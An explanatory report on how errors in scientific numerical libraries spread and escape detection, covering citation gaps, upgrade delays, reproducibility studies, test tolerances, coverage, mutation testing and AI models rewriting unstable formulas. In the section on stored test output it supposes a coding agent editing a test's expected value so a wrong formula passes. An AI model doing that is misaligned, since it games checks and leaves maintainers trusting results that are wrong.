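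Many papers mention no software. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026) cites a study by Howison and Bullard that found software mentioned in only 65 per cent of 90 biology articles. Formal citations made up only 31 to 43 per cent of the mentions in those articles, and *Best practices in software citation* (2026) gives figures as low as 16 to 25 per cent from larger studies.

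Another method is to trace which packages depend on which others. When Brown and colleagues did this for their dataset, 14 per cent of the Python packages had no mentions and appeared only as dependencies. The R package isoband, which calculates contour lines, also had no mentions. Yet it ranked in the top 1 per cent for centrality, a score that rises when papers mention a package and when important packages depend on it. Another highly central package, tifffile, reads a common scientific image format. It had four mentions, and a single developer maintains it.

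A faulty routine can also be many steps below the program a researcher uses. *PyPitfall* (2025) maps the dependencies of 378,573 Python packages. Most have short dependency chains, but some chains are 23 levels deep. *pymatgen* (2026) describes a computational materials science package that depends on the general numerical libraries and is itself used by hundreds of other packages. An error in NumPy could reach a materials scientist through two or three packages whose developers never edited the faulty code.

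Both methods have serious gaps. Brown and colleagues had to leave out LAPACK and similar C and Fortran libraries, because Python and R packages seldom list them as dependencies. Shared names also cause errors. Over 99 per cent of the mentions that the dataset assigned to the Python package tophat referred to an unrelated gene-sequencing program. Mockus reports that hand checks in *Don't mention it* (2024) found that 23 to 46 per cent of sampled "software mentions" did not refer to software. Mockus's own attempt to link papers to the code they use recovered none of 65 test cases that human readers had labelled.

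Download counts don't reliably measure how many people use a release. Automated testing services download the same package every time they run, while a single download by a university computing centre can serve hundreds of people.

### How quickly a release spreads

Most of the evidence on upgrades comes from general software, where habits may differ from those in science. According to research reviewed in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026), most projects specify dependency version ranges that accept new releases automatically. The developers of pymatgen set a minimum version for each dependency but avoid setting a maximum, because maximums make it hard to install packages together. Anyone who installs software on a new computer will therefore usually get the latest release, even if it is faulty.

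Existing installations change more slowly. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (2021) reports an average delay of seven to nine months between a release and its adoption in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. Some developers also pin a dependency to an exact version. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) found that pinning had become more common in npm since about 2020. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) found that outdated pins to popular libraries in Maven, a collection of Java packages, were a median of 370 days behind.

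Upgrading slowly protects users from a fault that developers notice and repair within weeks. But slow upgraders who have already installed the faulty version keep using it long after the repair. If a fault survives for six years, as the one in the NMR script did, almost every user will eventually install an affected version.

Few researchers seem to pin their package versions, or at least to publish the pins. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) examined 380 repositories that accompany published prediction models. Only 37.6 per cent listed their dependencies, and 21.6 per cent set any limits on versions. Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, searched 264 R projects on the Open Science Framework, where many social scientists deposit their materials, and found no file describing the required packages in 261 of them.

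The papers themselves rarely identify the exact software version. In Howison and Bullard's sample, authors gave some version information for 28 per cent of the software they mentioned, and a reader could find the specific version in only 5 per cent of cases.

### An exposure model

A simple multiplication gives a rough idea of how many conclusions a fault could change:

papers using the library × share calling the affected function × share on the affected version × share with inputs in the faulty range × share whose conclusion depends on the difference

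"Using the library" includes using it through another package. All the values in this example are invented.

| Factor | Invented value | Papers remaining | Evidence for the real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using the library | 100,000 | 100,000 | Partial counts, probably far too low for basic libraries |
| Share calling the affected function | 0.02 | 2,000 | Countable in shared code, but otherwise a guess |
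| Share on the affected version | 0.5 | 1,000 | Upgrade delays in general software |
| Share with inputs in the faulty range | 0.1 | 100 | A guess |
| Share whose conclusion depends on the difference | 0.05 | 5 | A guess, informed by a few cases |

In this example, 100 papers contain wrong numbers and 5 of them reach a different conclusion as a result. Nichols did the same kind of calculation for brain imaging using proportions from surveys of the literature, but no comparable surveys exist for most numerical functions.

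The share of a library's users who call a faulty function could range from almost all to very few. Nearly every NumPy user takes a mean at some point, while some of SciPy's special functions may have only a few dozen users. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* cites a finding that 73.3 per cent of projects with an outdated, vulnerable dependency did not use the vulnerable code, which leaves 26.7 per cent that might have. This is only a loose comparison, because JavaScript packages are often tiny and a project that installs one is likely to use most of it.

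Estimating the share of analyses with inputs in the faulty range requires knowing both the exact trigger and what researchers' data look like. For the one-pass variance formula, the trigger is a mean that is very large compared with the spread. Nobody has surveyed published datasets for that property, and many datasets are not public.

There is also little evidence on how often an error changes a conclusion. Hatton notes in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method* that researchers have put much more effort into counting defects than into measuring their effects on a program's output. *Reconstructing Subnational Labor Indicators in Colombia* (2025), which estimates regional employment figures, describes recalculating its results with newer versions of its dependencies. Upgrading the numerical libraries changed no count of people by more than 0.01. Upgrading the boosting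 library, which makes predictions by combining many small decision trees, changed one regional estimate of the working-age population by as many as 38,900 people and one industry's share by 1.3 percentage points. This does not necessarily mean that either version of the boosting library was faulty, but it shows that two ordinary upgrades can have very different effects on the same analysis.

Many of the factors are guesses, so the result is a very wide range. If the share calling the function is between 0.002 and 0.2, and the share with faulty inputs is between 0.01 and 0.5, then between 1 and 5,000 papers have wrong numbers.

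The multiplication also requires each share to be measured among the papers that remain after the previous step. In practice, people would probably measure each share across the whole literature, which gives a wrong result if the factors are related.

Suppose one field produces 10,000 of the 100,000 papers, and only papers in that field call the function or have data in the faulty range. Within the field, 20 per cent of papers call the function and every dataset is in the faulty range. The shares across the whole literature are still 0.02 and 0.1, so the model predicts 100 papers with wrong numbers, but the actual number is 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1,000.

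Air-pollution research was close to this situation, because many groups ran gam with its default settings on similar seasonal data. But the people whose data are most likely to trigger a fault can also be the least exposed to it. Astronomers who handle very large timestamps every day, for example, may have learned to subtract a constant before calculating a variance.

The affected papers also aren't independent of one another. A laboratory that reuses one script may publish 20 papers with the same error, so an average of 5 changed conclusions could mean none in most cases and dozens in a few. Combining studies doesn't necessarily help, because a fault that biases every estimate upwards biases their average too. The model also leaves out later papers that rely on a wrong number without running the faulty code.

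### Running the same analysis again

Rerunning an analysis with the same code, data and library version normally gives the same result, because the computer performs the same operations. Repeating the work, which is science's usual check on a doubtful result, therefore usually won't reveal an error in the library. The faulty variance routine will return −170.7 for the four values near a billion every time it runs. The main exceptions are programs that use random numbers and parallel programs that add numbers in a varying order. Their results can differ between runs, but even they will usually repeat a systematic error.

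Repeating an analysis can still expose missing files, copying mistakes and results that don't come from the published code. Several groups have tried it on a large scale, and most of the code they tested did not run.

*A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2021) tested 9,078 R files from 2,109 sets of research materials in Harvard University's public repository. The study ran each file in three versions of R, with a limit of one hour per file, and counted it as a success if it finished in any of them. Excluding files that timed out, 25 per cent ran successfully as shared, and 40 per cent did so after automatic repairs, such as removing folder names that existed only on the author's computer. About half of all the files timed out, so the true success rate is uncertain.

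A script that runs may still give a different answer from the published one. Trisovic and colleagues compared results by hand for only three sets of materials. In one, the output mostly matched, but some decimal digits in one file differed, possibly because a package was no longer available. The study's system installed the latest version of each missing package, so many scripts probably ran with newer libraries than their authors had used. Systematically comparing the outputs might have shown how often library updates change results.

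Samuel and Mietchen did compare outputs. They found 15,817 Python notebooks with declared dependencies and installed everything required for 10,388 of them. Only 1,203 ran without an error, of which 879 gave the same results as the original and 324, or 27 per cent, gave different ones. Library changes may explain some of the differences, but random numbers or updated online data would also produce them. In the prediction-model repositories, about a third of the projects that used random numbers had not fixed the starting value, so their results could vary from run to run even with identical software.

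More recent studies have tried to rebuild the software environment automatically. Saju and colleagues analysed the code of each R project to work out which packages it needed, then ran 460 scripts in containers, isolated environments that hold a program and all its dependencies. Only 119 scripts finished. Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, used containers for 443 of the earlier notebooks and fixed two thirds of the failures that missing dependencies had caused. But 53.7 per cent of the notebooks matched their original output poorly, mostly because of other crashes and randomness. This method can't fully restore the original environment, because a line that imports NumPy doesn't specify which version the author had.

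*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), a study in which people did the work by hand, reports a higher success rate. The researchers obtained enough data to test 145 of 600 papers from 62 journals. They reproduced 52.6 per cent of the 145 precisely and 72.1 per cent at least approximately. Where they had both the authors' data and code, the figures rose to 75.0 and 88.1 per cent.

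A result counted as "approximately" reproduced if it was within 15 per cent of the original value, or within 0.05 for a p-value. By that standard, the variance of 29.33 that should have been 30 would pass. Precise reproduction would not reveal the error either, because the faulty library would produce the same wrong digits again. Miske and colleagues say that a reproducible finding may still be wrong. Among their 62 journals, 19.4 per cent checked reproducibility before publication by mid-2025, up from 3.2 per cent in 2018. These checks are worthwhile, but a paper with a library error would probably pass them.

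AI agents now do this work too. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced 1,694 of 2,190 individual claims from 20 papers, or 77.4 per cent. Problems with the data explained most of the failures. Agents could make routine checks affordable, but an agent that installs the authors' version of a faulty library will get the same wrong answer.

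Pinning and containers therefore make it more likely that anyone repeating an analysis will also reproduce the faults in the original software. But they also allow a more useful test, which is to change the version of one library and leave everything else alone. The Colombian project used this test to trace its large differences to the boosting library. Changing all the packages at once would have shown only that the numbers had changed.

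### Running a different program

A second program written by other people is less likely to contain the same mistake. In the early 1990s, Les Hatton tested how far such programs agree by comparing independent implementations of the same seismic data processing algorithms on the same input data (Hatton, 1997, *The T-Experiments*). Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes, and this software turns the recordings into a picture of the rock layers.

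*How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) reproduces a summary of results from nine commercial-grade packages run with identical user settings. The average difference between their outputs grew by about 1 per cent for every 4,000 lines of code. At that rate, 20,000 lines of code would produce differences of about 5 per cent, far more than rounding in the final digits. The researchers also reported obvious flaws to the developers to try to reduce the disagreement. The industry had better quality control than most, with substantial sets of test data.

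The differences were systematic, so a geologist could mistake them for a real feature of the rock. Random differences would look like noise, which a geologist might discount.

In *Exploring the impact of analysis software on task fMRI results*, Bowring, Maumet and Nichols (2019) took data from three published brain imaging studies and tried to reproduce the main result of each with three major packages, AFNI, FSL and SPM. They found that the choice of package could considerably affect the final group result. A follow-up, *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results* (Bowring, Nichols and Maumet, 2021), looked for the stages of the analysis that were responsible. This comparison is more informative, because when two complete packages disagree, the cause could be anywhere in thousands of lines of code.

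Biologists who measure gene activity in individual cells face a similar choice, and many use Seurat (written in R) or Scanpy (written in Python). *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Rich, Moses and colleagues, 2024) found considerable differences between the two packages, and between versions of the same package. A biologist who never switches packages can therefore still get a different result after an upgrade.

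None of these comparisons alone shows which program is wrong, or whether any is. Two packages may define a quantity differently, as when one calculates variance by dividing by n and the other by n − 1. *Differential testing for machine learning* (2022) compares classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, from four popular packages. Even for a trivial baseline classifier, scikit-learn always gave different scores from two other packages because its developers had implemented the baseline differently.

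Rounding can also make two correct programs disagree by an amount that matters. An operating-system update can replace the basic mathematical functions that a brain-imaging program calls with slightly different ones that are equally valid. *Accurate simulation of operating system updates in neuroimaging using Monte-Carlo arithmetic* (2021) reports that the resulting variation was of a similar order of magnitude to effects at the level of individual subjects.

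The people making the comparison can also make mistakes. They have to translate every setting from one program to another, and some settings have no exact equivalent. Bowring, Maumet and Nichols's *Erratum* (2020) corrected Bowring and his colleagues' comparison after further work on the subject.

These ordinary causes are so common that most mismatches are probably not caused by a faulty library. When Miske and colleagues had the original data but had to write their own code, they failed to reproduce 57 per cent of papers precisely. In the invented example above, a library fault gives wrong numbers in one paper in a thousand. An investigator would therefore nearly always be wrong to blame the library for a mismatch, but would miss the fault without considering it as a possible cause.

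When packages disagree, the majority can be wrong. *Differential testing for machine learning* reports that scikit-learn and the Java package Weka gave equal results for one kind of classifier, while the R package Caret almost always differed significantly. A majority vote would count against Caret, but programs that look independent may call the same underlying library, or their developers may have copied the same textbook formula. For example, two packages that use the one-pass variance formula can agree on a wrong answer and outvote a third that uses the two-pass formula.

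A case where the right answer is known settles the matter. The variance of the four values near a billion is 30, which takes a few minutes to work out by hand. Nobody can check a picture of deep rock layers against the right answer until somebody drills.

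## How scientific libraries are tested and what the tests miss

To test a numerical routine, a developer needs a correct answer to compare with its output. She can work out the variance of four numbers by hand. But scientists often write a program because they don't know the answer, and then there may be nothing to compare the output with.

### The test oracle problem

Software engineers call the source of the correct answer, against which a program's output is checked, a test oracle. The developers of an online shop have an easy one because they know that three items at £5 each should cost £15. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker used the term "oracle assumption" for the belief that a tester can routinely tell whether an output is correct (Kelly, Gray and Shao, 2011, *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software*). Many textbook testing methods depend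 on this assumption, but it often fails for scientific programs.

*Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviewed 62 studies published before January 2013, and 30 per cent of them named the lack of an oracle, a way to tell whether a program's output is correct, as an obstacle. An oracle may be missing because the program calculates something nobody has calculated before, produces output too complicated to check, or implements a model so uncertain that no single answer is right.

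Developers of research software still struggle to work out what a test's output should be. *Testing Research Software* (Eisty, Kanewala and Carver, 2025) surveyed 131 of them. Of the 129 who answered the question, 75 said they had this trouble often or frequently, and nobody chose "never". One developer could estimate the expected outputs only to within 20 per cent. The difficulty limited how much 56 developers tested, and 13 of those had tests they never ran. Only 5 of the 16 respondents on computer science projects had trouble often or frequently, compared with 47 of the 75 respondents on science projects.

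### Substitutes for a known answer

A developer can work backwards to construct problems with a closed-form answer, meaning one that a formula gives directly. Wu and Mitchell describe how to do this for a routine that calculates integrals in *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*. The developer picks a function, differentiates it, and uses the routine to integrate the derivative. For example, the derivative of x² is 2x, so the integral of 2x from 0 to 2 must be 2² − 0² = 4.

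Checking that a routine returns 4 for the integral of 2x from 0 to 2 can fail to detect a change to a less accurate method. Suppose the routine uses Simpson's rule, which fits curves through sample points, and somebody replaces it with the cruder trapezoidal rule, which joins the points with straight lines. The test still passes, because 2x is a straight line and both rules return 4. The integral of 3x² over the same range is 8. With sample points at 0, 1 and 2, Simpson's rule returns 8 but the trapezoidal rule returns 9. Problems with closed-form answers tend to be easy, so testing on them may not expose a bad method.

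A stricter test runs the routine with smaller and smaller steps and checks how quickly the error shrinks. Simpson's rule has an order of accuracy of 4, so halving the step should divide the error by about 2⁴ = 16. For the trapezoidal rule, which has order 2, the error should fall by a factor of about 4. Someone has to judge whether a measured order of 3.95 or 3.89 is close enough to 4. Wu and Mitchell rank this test as the most rigorous of four common levels of testing, but they say it is hard to automate, so developers often skip it for minor code changes.

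Published tables of function values cover only selected inputs, to a limited number of digits. Rounding alone can put an entry with five significant digits off by up to 5 parts in 100,000, so comparing against it can't reveal an error of one part in 100,000. Kanewala and Bieman also describe reference data sets, which pair inputs with expected outputs. When a program's output differs from the expected output, the developer still has to find out whether the code is faulty or the equations are unsuitable.

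High-precision arithmetic avoids most rounding error by carrying, say, 50 digits instead of 16. Di Franco and colleagues mention PARI/GP, a slower but more rigorous package of this kind, as an example of what users compared library results with. Extra digits don't correct a wrong formula, such as a sample variance that divides by n instead of n − 1. So the high-precision version has to be written from the mathematical definition, not copied from the library's code.

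Sometimes a developer can check an answer without knowing it in advance. Di Franco and colleagues give the example of division with a remainder, where the developer can multiply the quotient by the divisor, add the remainder, and check that the result equals the original number. But a routine that divides 7 by 2 and returns 2 with remainder 3 would pass this check, since 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, so the test must also require the remainder to be smaller than the divisor.

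Kanewala and Bieman found no study that had measured how well the usual substitutes detect subtle faults.

### Stored output from an earlier version

When developers have no better oracle, they can save the program's current output and compare later versions with it. This is a form of regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. In the survey by Eisty and colleagues, 106 of 131 respondents did some kind of regression testing. Comparing against saved output suits speed-ups, which should leave the output unchanged.

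Testing against stored output can show whether a result has changed, but not whether it was right in the first place. If the BLOSUM program had come with a test that compared its output with the published BLOSUM62 matrix, the faulty program would have passed for 15 years and the corrected one would have failed. One respondent in Eisty and colleagues' study said that an earlier version can supply a reference for a complex physical simulation, but that it remains hard to tell whether the results are physically correct.

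A test can also miss an error if a contributor changes its expected value along with the code. Suppose a project tests the variance of four values near 10^8, with 30 as the expected result. The one-pass formula returns 29.33, so the test fails. The contributor, or a coding agent told to make the tests pass, can replace 30 with 29.33. The test then passes, and it will fail if someone later corrects the formula. Some projects have a command that rewrites all their stored results, so a reviewer might have to spot this number among hundreds. Maintainers can't forbid such edits, because a genuine fix may require one.

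*Clone and graft* (2015), by a group that had built scientific software for more than 15 years, recommends making new tests by copying and modifying existing ones. This makes tests easier to write, which matters when the alternative is no test. But the copies can inherit the original's easy inputs and loose tolerances.

### Why tests accept inexact answers

Tests can require an exact match for whole numbers, sorted lists and array dimensions, but not for most floating-point results. Rounding makes correct programs disagree in their last digits, so a test that required equality would fail on some machines where nothing was wrong. It would also reject improvements, since a change that recovers lost precision gives a different number.

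Tests therefore allow a tolerance. In NumPy, the function assert_allclose passes a result if

|actual − desired| ≤ atol + rtol × |desired|

Here "desired" is the expected value. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount, and the relative tolerance, rtol, is a fraction of the expected value. By default rtol is 10^−7 and atol is 0, so a variance that should be 30 can be off by up to 0.000003.

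A relative tolerance doesn't work when the expected value is zero, because any fraction of zero is zero. The sine of π is 0, but a computer can't store π exactly, and the sine of the number it does store is about 1.2 × 10^−16. A test that compares this result with 0 needs an absolute tolerance.

How strict an absolute tolerance is depends on the units. A related NumPy function, *allclose*, has a default atol of 10^−8. Green light has a wavelength of about 5 × 10^−7 metres, so this tolerance allows an error of 2 per cent if the wavelength is in metres. For a quantity of 10^−9, it accepts an answer of zero. The default rtol of *allclose* is 10^−5, a hundred times looser than that of *assert_allclose*, so a programmer who confuses the two can weaken a test considerably.

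The comparison has other lenient defaults. It treats two "not a number" values as equal, so if a fault produced the stored value, the test will keep passing while the fault remains. According to NumPy's documentation, an empty array also counts as equal to a single number. A change that made a routine return an empty array could therefore pass a test that expects a single number, unless the developer had turned on the "strict" option added in NumPy 2.0.0.

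Eisty and colleagues asked developers about tolerances, and 79 of the 126 who answered had difficulty choosing suitable ones. They described 28 ways of handling this, of which 7 were to adjust the tolerance, 6 were ad hoc and only 3 used a reference solution. Loosening a tolerance is sometimes right, for instance when a new compiler changes the last few digits, but it is also the easiest way to make a test pass after it has found a real error.

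### A small error that passes and then grows

Suppose a climate modelling library has a routine that moves water vapour around a simulated atmosphere. The routine should leave the total amount of water unchanged, but a fault adds one part in 10^5 at every step. The test starts with 100 units of water, runs one step and compares the new total with 100 using allclose with its default settings.

The routine returns 100.001, an error of 0.001. The test allows an error of up to 10^−8 + 10^−5 × 100 = 0.00100001, so the routine passes. A simulation runs the routine repeatedly, so after k steps the total is 100 × 1.00001^k. With half-hour steps, the error grows as follows.

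| Simulated time | Steps | Total water (should be 100) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 1 | 100.001 | 0.001% |
| 1 day | 48 | 100.048 | 0.048% |
| 30 days | 1,440 | 101.45 | 1.45% |
| 1 year | 17,520 | 119.15 | 19.1% |
| 10 years | 175,200 | 576.6 | 477% |

Somebody would notice a fivefold increase in the planet's water, but might mistake an extra 1.45 per cent after a month for real weather. The test would have caught the fault if it had used the default settings of assert_allclose, which allow a difference of only 0.00001. Even with the loose tolerance, it would have caught the fault by running two steps instead of one, because the error would have reached 0.002.

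Some errors don't grow like this. A fault in the code that converts the final total to other units would make the answer off by 0.001 per cent however long the simulation ran. Some methods even shrink earlier errors, because each round corrects the previous estimate. A safe tolerance therefore depends partly on what users do with the output, which the person writing the test may not know.

The test needed different inputs to catch the one-pass variance formula. The formula returns exactly 30 for the test's four values, so it would have passed even with a tolerance of zero.

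### What coverage measures

Many projects judge their tests by line coverage (also called statement coverage), the share of the code's lines that run during testing. Of the 111 developers who told Eisty and colleagues how they measure test quality, 74 used it. Low coverage is a useful warning because a line that never runs is untested.

High coverage is much weaker evidence. The single test on 4, 7, 13 and 16 runs every line of the one-pass variance routine, giving 100 per cent coverage, yet the same lines return a variance of −170.7 for the values near a billion. Coverage does not record which values a line was run on, or even whether the test checked the result.

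Branch coverage is stricter because it measures whether the tests exercise both outcomes of each condition in the code. Only 28 of the 111 developers used it, and tests with full branch coverage can still miss whole ranges of input. Di Franco and colleagues give an example from the GNU Scientific Library (GSL), a collection of numerical routines in C. Its code for a hypergeometric function, which appears in many physics problems, switched methods when the input x reached 100. When x was large and another input, a, was large and negative, the error was bigger than the result. Tests at x = 50 and x = 150 with a moderate value of a would cover both outcomes of the condition on x but might miss the error.

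Developers also cannot try every input. A double-precision number has 64 bits, which allow about 1.8 × 10^19 patterns. At a billion tests a second, testing a function of one such number on every pattern would take nearly 600 years, and the developer would still need an oracle to check each answer.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite catches faults by adding faults to the code. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, a changed constant or a missing line. It then runs the tests on each copy, called a mutant. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails. A surviving mutant is a fault that the tests would not catch, unless the edit made no difference to what the program does.

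For numerical code, the mutation score depends heavily on the test tolerance. If a mutant multiplies the variance by 1.00001, the routine returns 30.0003 instead of 30 for the four small values. With default settings, assert_allclose detects this error but allclose does not.

In *Using Code Mutation to Study Code Faults in Scientific Software*, Hook (2009) ran 1,155 tests on mutants of eight small numerical routines. He concluded that an oracle is of doubtful value if its uncertainty exceeds about 80 per cent of the expected output. At 80 per cent, a test would accept any result from 6 to 54 when the expected variance is 30. The threshold is probably this high because many of the planted faults change the output drastically, which makes them easier to find than silent errors.

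Hook and Kelly (2009), in *Mutation Sensitivity Testing*, found that a few well-designed tests can detect many faults, and that tightening the tolerance is often more effective than adding tests. Kelly, Gray and Shao confirmed the effect of tolerance in tests of small MATLAB functions. They recommend starting with random inputs, then adding tests at the boundaries of the physical problem and of the conditions in the code.

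Wu and Mitchell point out that Hook and Kelly used the original program as the oracle. Hook and Kelly's results therefore concern detecting changes to a program, not establishing that the original was correct. This limits how far the results apply to old defects, but makes them suitable for reviewing a speed-up.

Wu and Mitchell used mutants, which are copies of a program with small alterations, to judge the program instead of its tests. Accurate numerical methods rely on carefully chosen constants that make errors cancel, so almost any alteration to a correct program should make it less accurate. If many mutants are at least as accurate as the original, the original may be faulty. Wu and Mitchell tried this on three standard algorithms, of 4 to 32 lines each, and on 40 versions with deliberate bugs. Most mutants of the correct programs were less accurate, and most buggy versions were less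 sensitive to alteration. But both groups had exceptions, and Wu and Mitchell could not see how to automate the judgement.

Roker (2024), in *Understanding and augmenting scientific software testing practices*, measured how well the tests of several working scientific projects detected faults. He found low branch coverage, little sensitivity to extreme inputs, and calculations that the developers had not tested thoroughly. He then added metamorphic tests, which check that the output changes as expected when the input changes, and mutation testing results improved by up to 10 per cent for some types of fault. According to *Improving the Efficacy of Testing Scientific Software*, scientific projects rarely use mutation testing because they lack the resources.

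It is also uncertain how well planted faults represent real ones. Andrews (2005) compared the two in programs with known faults and concluded that automatically generated faults (mutants) behave much like real faults, while hand-planted faults seem harder to detect than real ones.

Tests with a perfect mutation score can still miss a bad rewrite. In the two-pass variance routine, the test on 4, 7, 13 and 16 catches the obvious mutants. Dividing by n gives 22.5, adding the mean instead of subtracting it gives about 563, and cubing the deviations instead of squaring them gives 0. The one-pass formula passes the same test because it is a different calculation that gives the same answer on easy data. A coding agent asked to make a routine faster is likely to make this kind of change, but mutation tools mostly make one-symbol edits and don't produce it.

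### How thoroughly researchers test

In Kanewala and Bieman's early review of testing practice, only 12 of the 62 studies applied any of the standard types of testing, such as testing single functions or whole systems, and 8 of those 12 used just one. Two studies mentioned measuring coverage. The review also found that scientists tend to see the code and the scientific model as one thing, so they run the program to check the model and seldom look for mistakes in the code itself.

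The more recent survey by Eisty and colleagues suggests that testing is now more common, at least among specialists. Of the 131 respondents, 116 tested individual functions. But 124 designed test cases by hand, and only 22 used tools to generate them. Only 36 worked on a project with anyone assigned to testing, and 17 had taken a formal course in testing. Four in five called themselves research software engineers, and the survey went out through mailing lists for such engineers. They probably test more than the average scientist.

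*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) asked a broader group, scientists who program, about version control, testing, code review and running checks automatically on each change. The typical respondent was familiar with two of these four practices, and 191 people, nearly a fifth, were familiar with none. Testing had particularly low uptake. More experienced programmers tended to follow more of the practices, but the correlation was modest (0.29).

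According to the working group paper *Do Research Software Engineers and Software Engineering Researchers Speak the Same Language?* (2025), many developers of research software write only a few tests with sample inputs and outputs, and would find the full range of testing methods excessive for what is often a short-lived prototype. That is reasonable for a script that will produce one graph, but it means the researcher's own code will often have no test that could detect a changed result after a library upgrade.

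### What 269 numerical bugs looked like

Bug reports also show what tests miss, because a developer who sees a test fail before merging a change will usually fix the code without filing a report. Di Franco and colleagues found their 269 numerical bugs by reading 828 reports and proposed changes from NumPy, SciPy, LAPACK, GSL and Elemental, a C++ library for linear algebra. They sorted the bugs into four categories.

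| Category | Bugs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: a mistake in the mathematics or the algorithm | 99 | 37% | SciPy replaced infinite limits with ±10^12 in an optimisation routine, which ruled out valid solutions beyond them |
| Special values: mishandled infinities, extremely small numbers or "not a number" | 76 | 28% | LAPACK returned "not a number" for a matrix filled with ones |
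| Convergence: successive approximations that go astray or take too long | 56 | 21% | GSL's hypergeometric function had an error larger than its result |
| Accuracy: digits lost to rounding | 38 | 14% | SciPy subtracted a probability close to 1 from 1 |

Each category's share of the bugs depends on how the researchers chose the reports. For NumPy and SciPy, they randomly sampled reports containing words such as "nan", "overflow" and "precision". This favours special-value bugs and leaves out reports of wrong answers that use none of these words. GSL accounted for 123 of the 269 bugs, including 39 of the 56 convergence bugs. In NumPy, two thirds of the bugs involved special values and none involved convergence, because NumPy relies on other libraries for most of its iterative calculations. Accuracy bugs may be the smallest category partly because a few lost digits are hard to notice.

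Wrong results were the most common symptom overall, but not in every library. They accounted for 106 of the 123 bugs in GSL and none of the 9 in Elemental, where 4 bugs caused crashes and 5 made the program slow. Elemental can increase the precision of its arithmetic when a calculation needs it, so calculations that would otherwise lose accuracy tend to run more slowly instead.

Failing tests revealed only a minority of the correctness bugs. Many of the bugs they revealed occurred on particular platforms, where a compiler had rearranged the code in a way its programmers did not expect. Di Franco and colleagues judged that simple pattern-matching could detect 12 of the 269 bugs, that deeper automatic analysis might detect another 77, and that detecting the other 180 would require knowledge of the mathematics involved. They saw no sign that the libraries' developers or users had used bug-detection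 tools, although the study dates from 2017 and practice may have changed.

### What maintainers can reasonably test

These figures make the large libraries look worse than they are. Di Franco and colleagues chose mature packages with thousands of dependent projects, and suggest that skilled developers had already found and fixed most of the basic faults. The test suites are good at catching errors on ordinary inputs, errors in results that have exact answers, and differences between platforms, since the same tests can run on many machines. They also help stop old bugs from returning if developers add a test with each fix.

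Extra checks slow a library down for everyone who uses it. Developers of the libraries disagreed about whether functions should always look for "not a number" in their inputs, and often added the check only after somebody had reported a wrong result. Long tests also take time. A simulated year of 17,520 steps would expose the faulty water routine, but a project that runs its whole test suite on every proposed change can't include many tests of that length. Some of Eisty and colleagues' respondents ran their tests nightly instead. That catches a fault a day late, which does little harm unless somebody publishes a release in between.

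## Experiments on AI models writing numerical and library code

Experiments can count errors that bug reports miss, provided the experimenters have a correct answer to compare with the model's work. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran such experiments on single formulas, short scientific programs and patches (sets of edits that fix a bug or add a feature) to real libraries.

### Rewriting unstable formulas

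*Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar, 2026) tested four AI models on two tasks. Phi4 and GPT-4o mini are small models from 2024, GPT-OSS 120B is from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 is from May 2026.

In the first task, the models looked for inputs that make a numerical routine lose accuracy. The 21 test programs came from the GNU Scientific Library, the matrix library Meschach and a set of summation routines. A model proposed inputs, the researchers ran the program on them in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and again in 256-bit arithmetic, and the model received the difference and tried again, for up to an hour. The best model beat FPGen, a conventional tool for finding such inputs, on nine programs, lost to it on nine and roughly tied on three. The models did well on long statistical formulas and surprisingly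 badly on simple ones. For the dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, FPGen found a relative error of about 2 in 10,000, while the best model found one of only about 2 in a million.

The second task is closer to an AI-written change. The models had to rewrite a formula so that it lost fewer digits but kept its mathematical meaning. Nguyen and colleagues built 2,037 formulas by substituting known unstable formulas into one another, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They rejected any rewrite that dropped a variable or all of the formula's conditions, then compared the remaining rewrites with the originals at many points, including points just above and below each condition's threshold.

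Herbie, a conventional tool that searches for better algebraic forms, improved 93.7 per cent of the formulas. At least one of the four models improved 67.2 per cent, and Opus 4.8 alone improved 45.5 per cent. But at least one model improved 79 of the 129 formulas that Herbie failed to improve.

### One rewrite, step by step

One of those formulas contains the expression (1 − cos u)/u². When u is close to 0, cos u is close to 1, and the subtraction cancels most of the correct digits. Opus 4.8 removed the subtraction with a school identity:

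1. The double-angle formula gives cos u = cos²(u/2) − sin²(u/2).
2. Since cos²(u/2) = 1 − sin²(u/2), this becomes cos u = 1 − 2 sin²(u/2).
3. Therefore 1 − cos u = 2 sin²(u/2).

The right-hand side calculates the small quantity directly. The table shows what a computer returns for each form in double precision.

| u | Correct value | (1 − cos u)/u² | 2 sin²(u/2)/u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4597 | 0.4597 | 0.4597 |
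| 2 × 10^−8 | 0.5000 | 0.5551 | 0.5000 |
| 10^−8 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0.5000 |

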